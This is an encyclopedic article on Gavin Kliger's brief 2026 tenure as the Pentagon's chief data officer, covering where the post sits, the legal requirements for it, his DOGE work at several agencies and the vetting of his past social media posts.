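# Gavin Kliger's appointment as the Pentagon's chief data officer

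## What the Pentagon announced and where the post sits

The Pentagon named Gavin Kliger, an American software engineer, as its chief data officer on March 6, 2026. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025.) A chief data officer is responsible for how an agency organises, shares and protects its data. The Pentagon also gave Kliger a central part in the military's AI projects. He probably held the post only briefly, since by late July 2026 the press was describing him as a former chief data officer and the co-founder of a military cybersecurity company.

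Kliger came to the post from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff and to rework the government's software. Elon Musk was its best-known figure in the first months. Small teams of DOGE engineers worked inside the agencies, and Kliger was on the Pentagon team.

### The announcement of March 6

MeriTalk reported that the appointment was announced in a post on X from the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the research and engineering office. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* quotes the post at length. In it, Michael's office called Kliger "a key leader in executing the department's AI strategy" and put him in charge of the "day-to-day alignment and execution" of the AI projects. He would also work directly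 with the country's frontier AI labs. His oversight was meant to ensure that the projects kept to their strategic purpose, got the data they needed and delivered quickly.

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general AI models. The Pentagon offers its staff some of these models on an internal platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed at the end of August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). When the Pentagon named Kliger, it was in open dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk one day earlier.

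The post included a statement by Kliger, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's new chief data officer to push 'AI capabilities to warfighters'* quoted in full. In the statement, which does not use the word "data", he spoke of "a global competition for military AI dominance" and described his mission as combining the private sector's innovation with the department's operational expertise. He promised "wartime urgency" in driving the "pace-setting projects", seven AI projects that the Pentagon has singled out for rapid delivery.

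In its account of Kliger's appointment, Breaking Defense did not report whom he was replacing or whom he would work for. It reported both for James "Aaron" Bishop, whom the Pentagon announced as deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity the same week. The Pentagon's announcement also did not explain how Kliger's work on the AI projects would fit with that of the officials already running them, or what he could do if a military service held back its data. Reuters asked the Pentagon for further comment and received no immediate answer (*Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*). Kliger replied in an email that he was honoured to take the role, and he denied supporting extremists, a question that his past social media posts had raised.

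### From the defense secretary to the data officer

The AI strategy that Kliger was to help execute is a memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from early January 2026. ClearanceJobs describes its general aim as an "AI-first" military that adopts AI through speed, experimentation and constant adaptation. The strategy covers warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise" operations, the Pentagon's term for its own administration. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that Hegseth assigned the seven pace-setting projects to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

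Hegseth chose a new head for that office at the same time, naming Cameron Stanley in a January 12 speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*. He also set up a "barrier removal" team in Michael's office. The team may waive non-statutory requirements and can refer anything that slows AI projects to the deputy secretary of defense, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The seven projects therefore had an owner and a way to report obstacles about two months before the Pentagon named Kliger.

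The line of command for AI runs from Hegseth and his deputy to Michael, and then to Stanley. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 14, 2025, when the deputy secretary moved it under the research and engineering office (CDAO, 2025). Some analysts warned that the move could bury the Pentagon's AI work a level further down. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, told Federal News Network in May 2026 that the reverse had happened. He gave the modest example that the AI office no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering technology. Mapes was speaking for an organisation that had reason to present the move as a success, and he offered no figures for the greater speed he claimed.

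Michael's responsibilities go well beyond AI. He has brought several innovation organisations under his control, including the Defense Innovation Unit, and has cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six, one of which is applied AI. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Taps Cameron Stanley to Lead Applied AI* (2026) reported in February that Stanley is the senior official for that area as well as head of the AI office. The role covers data and analytics along with AI. According to Stanley's biography in CDAO's *Leadership*, he was chief data officer for the under secretary for intelligence and security from 2022 to 2024, after a year in charge of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme. He came to his present job from Amazon Web Services.

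Mapes is a former career intelligence officer. According to CDAO's front page, he is responsible for executing the pace-setting projects and the enterprise platforms, the software that serves the whole department. By September 2026, Stanley and Mapes had three deputies under them, one each for the warfighting, intelligence and enterprise "mission areas". CDAO groups the seven projects under the same three headings, so each project's nearest senior manager is probably one of these deputies.

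The chief data officer's place in this line is less certain. Kliger most likely worked within the AI office, under Stanley, with direct access to Michael, but this is an inference from where the Pentagon published things. No order or organisation chart from his months in the post has come to light showing whom he reported to. The department built the AI office in 2021 and 2022 from four organisations, including the Pentagon's earlier chief data officer and his staff, according to CDAO's *Organization*. Kliger's official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Gavin Kliger*, was also on the AI office's website in April 2026. But Michael's office announced the appointment, and Kliger was chief data officer of the whole department, whereas Stanley's subordinates are mostly "deputy chief digital and AI officers" or programme directors.

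### Three officials and the same seven projects

Kliger's biography describes his duties more fully than the announcement does and, unlike the announcement, lists his data work before the pace-setting projects. He oversees the design and building of the department's "federated data architecture", in which each part of the organisation keeps its own data but follows common rules so that others can find and use it. He also enforces the "data decrees", Pentagon rules that require its components to share and catalogue their data. According to the biography, he "oversees" the pace-setting projects by keeping them from interfering with one another, holding them to the department's strategy and making sure they have the data they need.

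Little of this was Kliger's alone, given the duties of Stanley and Mapes. Stanley leads both data and AI strategy. His team also defines how to measure how quickly the projects put AI into use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley Starts as DOW's Chief Digital and AI Officer*.

| Official | Data | Pace-setting projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Stanley | Leads the strategy for spreading data, analytics and AI through the department | His team defines the measures of deployment speed | CDAO; ExecutiveGov |
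| Andrew Mapes | Oversees the enterprise platforms | Oversees execution | CDAO |
| Gavin Kliger | Oversees the federated data architecture and enforces the data decrees | Oversees the projects; handles their day-to-day alignment and execution | U.S. Department of War; GovCIO Media & Research |

The overlap is closest between Kliger and Mapes. Both men "oversee" the seven projects, and the official descriptions of both roles mention "execution". A sensible division might make Mapes responsible for delivery while Kliger obtains data and settles conflicts between projects. The biography fits that division better than the announcement does, because the announcement gave Kliger a share in execution.

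Other officials shared the work. By September Liz Chirico was directing the War Data Platform, the department's main system for data analysis. Kaydee James, the AI office's chief of staff and a former chief of staff of the U.S. DOGE Service, was helping to plan and carry out that platform and the pace-setting projects. MeriTalk wrote that Kliger oversaw the launch of GenAI.mil while he was with DOGE, and the AI office's leadership page lists David Jin, now acting deputy for the enterprise area, as leading its rollout. Both accounts can be true. But an outsider could not have told from the published descriptions whether Kliger, Mapes or Stanley would have had to answer for it if one of the seven projects had missed its deadline in April 2026.

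Mapes, of the AI office, described the pace-setting projects to Federal News Network and then warned that none of the AI tools would succeed unless the department put its "data house in order". The article does not mention Kliger, although his job description covered both subjects. The omission is weak evidence of anything, because Mapes was promoting his own office and may not have thought to bring up a colleague.

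By title and assigned duties, Stanley was the head of the Pentagon's AI work, with Michael above him. Kliger was to be a leader in executing a strategy that Hegseth had issued and given to Stanley's office to carry out. The claim that Kliger would "lead" the Pentagon's AI efforts, which spread widely in March, therefore overstated his role. It appeared in Reuters's headline, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* opened with much the same statement. The claim had some basis, since Michael's office called him a key leader and placed him "at the center" of its most ambitious AI work. *Gavin Kliger Named Pentagon Chief Data Officer* (Edwards, 2026) was more accurate in saying that he would "help oversee and execute" the department's AI work.

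The post may carry more influence than his rank suggests. AI projects that use military data depend on whoever can make the services release it, and the announcement gave Kliger direct contact with the companies whose models the Pentagon wanted. It is hard to say how much he used either source of influence, because no testimony to Congress, public speech or signed memorandum from his months as chief data officer is publicly known.

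### How long Kliger held the post

The Pentagon seems not to have announced Kliger's departure, and no exact date has surfaced, but press coverage narrows it to a period of under three months. In early May 2026, WIRED still described him as the Pentagon's chief data officer in *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup*, a story about another member of DOGE. By mid-June, MacColl and Varnham O'Regan were reporting in *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup* that Kliger and two other former DOGE engineers, Luke Farritor and Jack Stein, were raising money from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. It is unclear whether he had left the Pentagon by then.

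By July the company was called Cathedral. Jeans reported in *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation* that it had started "in recent months", citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* lists Kliger among four founders, the fourth being Marko Elez, and refers to Kliger's Pentagon post in the past tense. It also links Kliger to the department's legal fight with Anthropic during his time there. ExecutiveBiz reported that Cathedral plans to seek US government contracts for offensive and defensive cyber operations.

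If these accounts are right, Kliger served for at least two months and at most about four and a half. The AI office's website is consistent with that. It carried his biography in April, but in September its leadership page had biographies of nine other officials, from Stanley down to the deputy for policy, and not his. None of the nine had the title of chief data officer.

The website has since become a less useful guide. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) shows that Stanley was still speaking for the office on November 13, when the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Later that month, only he and Mapes remained on the leadership page, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). An unnamed source suggested to Vincent that several senior roles in the office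 were unfilled, and Pentagon spokespersons did not give her a current list of its leaders. No successor to Kliger is publicly known as of early December 2026, so the post may be vacant or may have been filled without a public announcement.

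## Choosing a chief data officer: the legal requirements and Kliger's career

Federal law gives the defense secretary less freedom in choosing a chief data officer than in choosing most of his senior staff. Section 3520 of title 44 of the US Code requires the head of each agency to designate one and sets conditions on who may hold the post. Congress enacted the current version in January 2019 as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, or Evidence Act, which aimed to make agencies manage their data better and use it to evaluate their programmes.

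### What the law requires

*Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* requires an agency's chief data officer to be a "nonpolitical appointee employee in the agency". The Government Publishing Office certified the GovInfo text on March 12, 2026, six days after the Pentagon named Kliger. The agency head must choose the officer on the basis of "demonstrated training and experience" in data management, governance, collection, analysis, protection, use and dissemination. Governance includes creating and maintaining data standards, and the experience should extend to techniques for protecting confidential data and removing identifying details. The statute sets no minimum number of years and does not require a degree, earlier government service or knowledge of the agency's field.

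It then lists 14 duties. The chief data officer manages data throughout its life cycle, standardises formats, and arranges for data to be shared and published where the law allows. The officer also works with the chief information officer to remove technical barriers to access, helps officials who evaluate programmes obtain data, and encourages the public to use what the agency publishes. Each year, the officer must report to one committee in each house of Congress on the agency's compliance, naming any requirement it could not carry out.

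The Pentagon's account of Kliger's job mentions few of these statutory duties. According to the announcement quoted by GovCIO Media & Research, he was to secure "critical data access" for AI projects, which corresponds to two of the duties, meeting the agency's data needs and making the most of its data. His official biography does not mention publication, statistics or confidentiality either. He was still responsible for them, because the law assigns them to the chief data officer regardless of the agency's job description.

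In July 2019, Russell Vought, then acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explained the new law to agencies in *Phase 1 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Vought, 2019). He called for "a senior staff person in the agency with the required qualifications" and made the chief data officer chair of a new data governance body, a group of senior managers who set and enforce the agency's priorities for data. (Vought returned as OMB's director in 2025.) The Department of Justice describes convening and coordinating this work as one of the officer's most important responsibilities, so much of the job is committee work with officials who control their own data.

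Vought's memorandum also told agencies to publish the officer's name on a web page and keep it current, which makes it harder to leave the post vacant without people noticing. The Pentagon has recently removed such information from its AI office's website. Savan Kong, the Pentagon's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that doing so during a transition damages trust. He was speaking mainly of the people who run Maven, the military's main AI-enabled command software.

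### A political or a career appointment

The words "nonpolitical appointee" are open to interpretation. WorkScoop reported in 2019 that the law required 24 major agencies to choose someone "who is not a political appointee". Results for America's *Evidence Act Brief* (2019) gives a stricter interpretation, that the law calls for a "career senior staff person". The distinction matters because the government also employs people who are neither political appointees nor career civil servants, such as consultants on temporary terms. DOGE used such arrangements. Amy Gleason, its official administrator, was also an "expert/consultant" at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to a court filing cited in *Some DOGE staffers hold high-powered jobs at multiple federal agencies* (2025), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

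It is unclear what kind of appointment Kliger held at the Pentagon. His U.S. Department of War biography gives his title, duties and earlier employers but not his legal status. Official biographies sometimes include this. CDAO's biography of Mapes, for example, lists a past "non-career" post in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. Such posts are a common form of political appointment.

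Kliger's designation broke the plain wording of the law if he was a political appointee, whatever his qualifications, but met that condition if he was a career employee. A temporary appointment outside both categories would probably satisfy the wording of the statute but not Results for America's stricter reading. A detail, in which a federal employee is temporarily posted to another agency, would raise a separate problem because the law requires an employee "in the agency". According to the biography, he worked at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, "prior to his current position", which suggests but does not prove that he had joined the Pentagon's own staff.

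His earlier postings show how hard such questions can be to answer. In a February 2025 hearing on the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a Justice Department lawyer told the judge that Kliger and Luke Farritor were there on detail from other agencies. When the judge asked which agencies, the lawyer did not know and blamed his unit's caseload and the loss of half its staff, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

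The practical effect of a breach would probably have been small. Section 3520 contains no penalty, and its only means of enforcement is the annual report to Congress. Hegseth could also have issued any instruction on data himself, or through Michael or Stanley, so the services would have gained little by challenging Kliger's status. The requirement for a career officer matters more for continuity. Unlike a political appointee, who serves only as long as the leadership wants, a career officer can stay when an administration changes and has some protection against dismissal for giving unwelcome advice, such as that a set of records is too sensitive to release.

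Weeks after Trump returned to office, his administration asked agencies to make it easier to install political appointees as chief information officers, according to Nextgov's *Agriculture taps DOGE associate as its tech lead, reassigning previous CIO* (2025). The Agriculture Department then gave its chief information officer job to a DOGE associate named Berry, who had 15 years of software experience, mostly in start-ups. For chief data officers, however, the ban on political appointees is written into law, and only Congress can remove it.

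### From Berkeley to the personnel office

Kliger has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. He graduated in 2020, according to an online encyclopedia entry. His official biography lists two private employers, LinkedIn and Databricks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he worked at Twitter before Musk bought it in 2022, but does not mention LinkedIn.

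Kliger spent nearly five years as a software engineer at Databricks, according to ProPublica's *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*, a tracker of DOGE staff. He was a senior software engineer by the end, according to The Jackpot's *Young Techies Underpin Musk's Drive to Slash Size of US Government*, a repost of a Reuters report. Those years account for almost all the time between his graduation and his arrival in government in early 2025, so any work at LinkedIn or Twitter was probably an internship or a very short first job.

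His time at Databricks is the strongest part of his record for the Pentagon post. The company sells cloud software that large organisations use to store, catalogue and analyse their data and to build AI models on it. An engineer there would see why data from different departments often does not fit together, and what it takes to make one system read another's records. His biography mentions "big data engineering" and "large-scale system architecture" but names no product or project, so it is difficult to know how much of this work he designed and how much he carried out for others.

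The news site NOTUS found in Kliger's public financial disclosure that he had gone on "unpaid indefinite leave" from Databricks, rather than resigning, to join DOGE.

At OPM, Kliger was senior adviser to the director for technology and delivery. The official biography credits him with directing "strategic technical modernization efforts", again without an example. Court records cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer show that he held two job titles at OPM at once, along with positions at the Agriculture Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. OPM seems to have been largely a base for his work elsewhere.

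ProPublica connects Kliger to eight agencies. Federal employees traditionally have one job in one agency, and working in several at once is rare. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, told the Post that the practice might suit a technology company but was a "huge problem" in agencies that keep people safe. He said DOGE staff in general "have no business doing what they're doing". Harrison Fields, a White House spokesman, did not directly address the multiple jobs, but said the Cabinet and DOGE were working together "efficiently and effectively" to end waste, fraud and abuse.

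### The email that closed USAID's headquarters

On February 3, 2025, USAID staff received an email announcing that their Washington offices would be closed that day. ProPublica reported that replies went to Kliger at a USAID address. According to the encyclopedia entry, Kliger sent the message himself, before 1 a.m., to the agency's entire staff. In both versions, he already had a working USAID email account and a role in delivering the order.

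Neither account shows that he made the decision. The entry cites a Financial Times report whose headline linked the closure to Musk's announcement of a plan to shut the agency down, which suggests that the decision came from people well above Kliger. In court, the government argued that USAID's own officials had carried out the cuts and that DOGE only gave advice. Lawyers for more than two dozen USAID workers replied that DOGE members inside the agency were "not similar to employees of USAID", and cited Kliger's work in other agencies as an example. In March 2025, a federal court ordered Musk and DOGE to stop dismantling the agency. An appeals panel later set the order aside, and at about the same time the administration moved to dissolve the agency formally.

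The episode has little bearing on his qualifications for the Pentagon post, because sending an email requires no skill with data. It does show that DOGE's leaders trusted him with a drastic instruction in his first weeks in government.

### Data plans at the tax agency

Kliger arrived at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later in February and told senior officials that he was there to root out waste, fraud and abuse. Three people with direct knowledge of the meeting told the Post that he put five government laptops on the conference table and asked for a sixth, which would give him access at the IRS. The request was ordinary, since agencies issue their own equipment, but the laptops were a sign of how many agencies he was serving.

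How he used the access is more relevant, but there is little evidence of it. According to the encyclopedia entry, which cites WIRED, Kliger and another DOGE member, Sam Corcos, drew up plans to modernise the IRS's data systems. They proposed connecting the agency's separate databases through a common application programming interface (API), which software can use to request records. The entry also cites a February 21 New York Times report headlined "I.R.S. Bars Musk Ally From Seeing Personal Information". The agency evidently wanted an outside engineer's help without giving him access to individual tax records.

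The API is the closest thing in his government record to the work of a chief data officer. The Pentagon's federated data architecture has the same basic aim and the same danger, since a gateway for combining records also makes them easier to misuse if its controls are weak. But the entry describes a proposal, not a finished system, and Kliger did not stay long. The entry dates his agreement for a 120-day detail to February 7 and the end of the detail to April 17, about ten weeks later. The end date is doubtful, because the entry's only source for it is the February agreement.

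According to the entry, the IRS lost about 25,000 employees in those months, a quarter of its workforce, through layoffs, buyouts, early retirement and ordinary departures. The National Taxpayer Advocate also praised the tax filing season. The entry gives no evidence connecting Kliger personally with either, so neither can count for or against him.

### Grant cuts at the Agriculture Department

The best record of how Kliger worked comes from the Agriculture Department, because a lawsuit over terminated grants made his emails public. NOTUS reported on them in detail. In the emails, Kliger, a DOGE engineer in his mid-twenties, set a target and a deadline for officials with far more experience, apparently with the support of the secretary, Brooke Rollins.

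Kliger wanted the department to review its climate-related awards and to cut a further $120 million within days. On February 19, 2025, a policy official sent draft guidance to Lynn Moaney, the deputy chief financial officer, and asked whether it would "encapsulate what Gavin is looking for". Under the draft, staff would have to report awards for climate activities that did not demonstrably benefit farmers or producers. Its examples of what the department would probably disallow included climate modelling and consulting.

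A few hours later Moaney sent the guidance to Kliger for approval and told him her team could not meet the Monday deadline because someone had to open and read every grant. She offered to deal with one large Forest Service programme by Monday and asked for more time for the rest. Kliger approved the guidance with small changes and agreed to the extension. In return he asked whether staff could review all climate grants in the period and so "exceed our 120m goal significantly". He also wrote that he and his colleagues were building tools to help with grant reviews at other agencies. He hoped to bring these to the department, but they were "still a ways away".

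Kliger wrote in an email to Moaney that Rollins had told him at a meeting that she supported both the target and the review. He was also preparing a memorandum for her to sign, which he and another DOGE member, Michael Cole, discussed with lawyers for about a week. Rollins's chief of staff asked the court to keep the records of those discussions sealed, arguing that disclosure would discourage officials from giving candid advice.

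By March 24 the department had terminated more than $1.2 billion in awards since Trump took office, according to an internal estimate. As much as $1.18 billion of that money had returned to the department. The emails show that Kliger commissioned and approved the guidance, set the target and pressed for more. They do not show how much of the department-wide total came from his review, or whether the climate cuts ever reached $120 million, which would be about a tenth of it.

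Kliger did not respond to NOTUS's request for comment. A department spokesperson declined to answer questions about his mandate but said that everyone on its "efficiency team" was a department employee working at Rollins's direction. That is a fair answer on formal responsibility, but it fits less well with the order of events, because officials were drafting guidance to Kliger's wishes before he reported the secretary's approval. Floodlight's *'Farming in the dark'* found a similar pattern across the department, where court records and Rollins's testimony showed DOGE influencing decisions ranging from policy language to which offices stayed open.

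The episode was mixed preparation for the Pentagon. Kliger got a large bureaucracy to act within days, accepted a reasoned objection from a career official and saw that software could replace some slow manual reading. But he set the target before anyone had read the grants, and a data officer is supposed to help an agency reach conclusions from its records.

### The remaining postings

ProPublica also connects Kliger with the Federal Trade Commission, the National Institutes of Health and Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. A person who spoke to the Post said he was at the commission in April 2025, and the encyclopedia entry says he was at Voice of America's headquarters about two weeks before the administration placed most of the broadcaster's staff on leave. He is not known to have made any decisions at these agencies. His time at the consumer bureau, where he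 took part in mass layoffs, raised questions about his investments.

Kliger had worked in defence only briefly before March 2026. Besides his part in GenAI.mil, he had worked on the Drone Dominance Program, an effort to supply troops quickly with American-made attack drones, as DefenseScoop reported. According to the encyclopedia entry, he joined the Pentagon's DOGE team in December 2025. If that is right, he had been in the department for about three months when Michael's office announced his promotion.

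### Did he meet the standard?

Kliger probably met the law's condition on qualifications, though not by a wide margin. Nearly five years at a data company gave him experience in managing, analysing and using data, and the statute lets the agency head decide how much is enough. His public record shows much less experience in governance, standards and the protection of confidential information. He may have done such work at Databricks, where engineers build access controls for customers with sensitive data, but no source describes it. It is still unclear whether he met the condition on political status, which matters more because technical ability cannot make up for failing it.

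The argument in Kliger's favour is that the Pentagon has many officials who can write a data policy but fewer who can judge whether a system will work or whether a supplier's promise is plausible. An engineer can judge both without relying on contractors. Kliger also had the leadership's confidence, which helps a good deal when a military service doesn't want to share its data. Conservatives made a broader case for all the young DOGE engineers. Fortune (2025) reported that influential figures on the right saw them as some of the world's best minds, sent to rescue the government from bureaucratic bloat. This praise for the group is not evidence of what any one member achieved.

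Critics of DOGE focused on its engineers' inexperience. The Jackpot's *The Young, Inexperienced Engineers Aiding Elon Musk's Government Takeover*, a repost of a WIRED report, described six men with "little to no government experience" in critical roles. Kliger was one of them, according to the encyclopedia entry. *Elon Musk's young engineers pose 'the single greatest insider threat risk'* (Pigman, 2025) reported stronger warnings from security experts and described the DOGE engineers as "unvetted and inexperienced outsiders" with unprecedented access. A White House spokesperson told ProPublica that those leading the work had appropriate security clearances and were complying fully with federal law.

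By March 2026 Kliger had spent about a year in federal agencies and had seen more of them than most civil servants do in a career, so the objection that he had no government experience was out of date. The stronger objection is that he never stayed anywhere long. Organisations that distrust one another take years to agree on common data standards, and someone has to be there when the first version fails. His best-documented successes came from setting short deadlines with a Cabinet secretary's backing. That approach can get a dataset released, but it is less suited to making the military services keep the data accurate after the pressure has passed.

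Colleagues in the AI office could supply some of the military experience that Kliger lacked. Besides serving as a data officer, Stanley had advised the head of US Southern Command on science and technology. Liz Chirico, who runs the War Data Platform, has more than 16 years' experience in technology and procurement, much of it with the Army. An engineer who knew little about the military could still have been useful as chief data officer if he took advice from colleagues like these on which data the services could safely release.

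## Vetting past statements: the social media posts and his reply

The statute on chief data officers contains no character test, so the Pentagon relies on the checks that apply to federal employees generally. The people vetting Kliger had a specific report to examine. A year before his appointment, Reuters reported that he had shared posts on X by a white supremacist and by a self-described misogynist. Reuters repeated the finding on the day the Pentagon named him.

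### The posts

Reuters published the original report, *Staffer with Musk's DOGE amplified white supremacists online*, on February 7, 2025, when Kliger was at OPM. It covers posts from October 2024 to January 2025 and describes two reposts and one comment of his own.

The most serious of the posts is Kliger's repost of Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist whom Facebook, YouTube and Twitter have at times banned for hate speech. On December 4, 2024, Fuentes mocked a post that praised a photo of an apparently white couple with two light-skinned children and a dark-skinned baby. He wrote of "adopted Black kids" and used a pejorative term for women. Kliger later removed the repost, but Reuters examined a copy in the Internet Archive. Reuters could not identify the people in the photo.

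Kliger also reposted Andrew Tate, a British-American influencer whom Romanian prosecutors were investigating for human trafficking and other offences, which he denies. In the post, Tate told foreigners to respect British culture and "standards of hygiene" or lose their visas. The post is about immigration, so it is poor evidence of Kliger's opinion of Tate's views on women.

The comment Kliger wrote himself was about a migrant shelter that New York's mayor was considering closing. He suggested leaving the migrants alone for a few months because it would be "much more convenient to deport them all if they are in one spot".

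Reuters's headline refers to "white supremacists", but the article names only one, Fuentes, and describes only one repost of him. There may have been more, because the article also refers generally to reposted "comments" by Fuentes. The number matters because a habit of reposting him would call for a different judgement than a single repost.

Forbes reviewed scores of Kliger's archived posts from November and December 2024, and the Daily Beast's *Meet the Gen-Z DOGE Minion Set to Access Taxpayers' Secrets* summarises the findings. In his own remarks, Kliger used a slur for people with intellectual disabilities to insult Hillary Clinton. He wondered about the "kickbacks" when Joe Biden promised $1 billion in aid to African countries, and he argued for ending public funding of the press and universities. Forbes also reported that he had demanded military tribunals and executions for undocumented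 migrants who commit crimes. The Daily Beast does not quote that post, so it is hard to tell whether he was making a proposal or venting.

Forbes concluded that Kliger enjoyed "the odd racist and ableist joke". However, none of his own remarks quoted in these accounts is explicitly about race. The evidence on race is mainly the Fuentes repost and the magazine's general description of the rest of his posts.

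### Kliger's reply

Kliger did not answer Reuters's emails and texts in February 2025, and an OPM spokeswoman declined to comment. After Reuters contacted him on the evening before publication, the public could no longer view his X account.

The first version of Reuters's March 6, 2026 report still had no reply from Kliger. The updated version quoted an email in which he wrote, "The suggestion that I support 'bigots,' 'extremists,' or white supremacists is categorically untrue." Neither version described any new posts.

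In the quoted sentence, Kliger denies support but does not dispute that he shared the posts or explain why he did. He may have said more in the email, since news agencies quote selectively, but no fuller statement is publicly known. A short explanation of the Fuentes repost would have helped him, for example that he had not known who Fuentes was or that he regretted sharing the joke. Only he can explain why he shared it, and without that explanation his denial has to be weighed against the repost.

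### Who objected

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that investigates federal officials' business ties, made the longest case against Kliger. Its profile, *DOGE Agent* (2025), accuses him of promoting "racist beliefs" and of defending alleged sex criminals. The group published the profile in February 2025 and last updated it that April, before his Pentagon appointment.

The profile relies on Reuters for the reposts. It adds that Kliger wanted a pardon for Derek Chauvin, the police officer convicted of murdering George Floyd. It also examines his newsletter, in which he endorsed Hegseth in November 2024 and then defended Matt Gaetz, a former congressman, against allegations that Gaetz had paid for sex with a minor, which Gaetz has denied. In a later newsletter post, Kliger credited his "political awakening" to a 2013 essay by Ron Unz, who later founded a website that Reuters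 has called white supremacist. This last point is weak because Unz was the publisher of The American Conservative when he wrote the essay, and the profile acknowledges that it is unclear whether Kliger kept up with his later work.

The objection to Kliger's Pentagon appointment rests mainly on press reports. No letter from members of Congress or statement from a civil rights group about his posts is known from the weeks after March 6, and DefenseScoop did not mention the posts in its report on the appointment.

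Two other Pentagon appointments drew more organised opposition. In 2025 Representative Laura Friedman led a letter to Hegseth about Kingsley Wilson, whom he had promoted to press secretary. According to JTA (2025), Wilson had posted a neo-Nazi talking point about Leo Frank, a Jewish man murdered by a mob in Georgia in 1915, and had several times supported the "Great Replacement" theory. The Anti-Defamation League and the American Jewish Committee condemned her appointment. Seven senators made a similar protest against Anthony Tata, the nominee for under secretary for personnel, over what they called bigoted remarks and conspiracy theories (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Senate Democrats Demand Trump Defense Department Nominee Withdraw*, 2025).

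Both cases differ from Kliger's in ways that help explain the silence. Critics could quote Wilson's and Tata's own words. Tata also needed the Senate's consent, so senators could question him, whereas a defense secretary can name a chief data officer without a hearing.

### Suitability for federal employment

Three sets of rules govern what the government may do about a civilian's past speech. The first is the suitability regulations that OPM issues for most career posts. Under these, officials may reject someone only for reasons on a fixed list, which includes misconduct in earlier jobs, criminal or dishonest conduct, a deliberate false statement in the application, and activities meant to overthrow the government by force. They then weigh how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and what the job involves. For posts outside these regulations, which could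 include Kliger's, agencies make a similar judgement of "fitness".

The list does not include offensive opinions. A revision that OPM completed in December 2024 added conduct associated with violent extremism, such as using intimidation to deny others their constitutional rights or inciting people to illegal acts, but sharing a joke about an adopted child is neither of these. Lying about the posts during vetting would be much more damaging than the posts themselves, because it would count as a false statement. Complaints about Kliger's conduct at the consumer bureau would also fit the list better than anything he wrote on X.

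### The security clearance guidelines

A clearance is a separate decision about access to classified information. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the process, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The adjudicators who grant or refuse clearances follow 13 guidelines that took effect in 2017, two of which could apply to social media posts.

The guideline on allegiance covers sympathy with people who advocate force or other illegal means to stop others from exercising their rights. The guideline on personal conduct is broader and covers questionable judgement, dishonesty and unwillingness to follow rules. Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators also consider factors including how often the conduct occurred, the person's age and motive, and how likely it is to happen again. Unlike criminal courts, which give defendants the benefit of the doubt, adjudicators resolve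 doubts in favour of national security.

Under a 2016 directive, investigators may search an applicant's publicly available social media but may not demand passwords. After Kliger restricted his account, they would have been unable to see new posts but could still have read the archived copies that journalists had already found.

### Free speech and public employees

The First Amendment protects government employees more than private ones because it does not bind private employers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had fired him over a letter to a newspaper. Under the test that grew out of the case, a court first decides whether the employee was speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, it weighs the interest in that speech against the employer's interest in running its service without disruption.

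Kliger's comments on immigration and foreign aid would easily pass the first stage, and the reposts probably would too. In *Bland v. Roberts* (2013), a federal appeals court treated a Facebook "like" as protected speech. In *Hernandez v. City of Phoenix* (2022), another federal appeals court held that a police sergeant's shared posts denigrating Muslims addressed matters of public concern.

The balancing stage is less favourable to a senior official. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court protected a clerk in a constable's office who, on hearing that someone had shot President Reagan, said she hoped a second attempt would succeed. The Court ruled for her partly because she had no policymaking role and no contact with the public. It added that an employee's duty to be careful about what she says grows with her authority. A chief data officer who sets rules for a whole department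 has far less protection than the clerk.

These cases mostly limit the government's power to dismiss or reject someone for his views, and critics cannot use them to force it to do so. Hegseth was free to regard the posts as irrelevant. Courts also rarely review the merits of a clearance decision, following *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

### The Pentagon's rules on extremism

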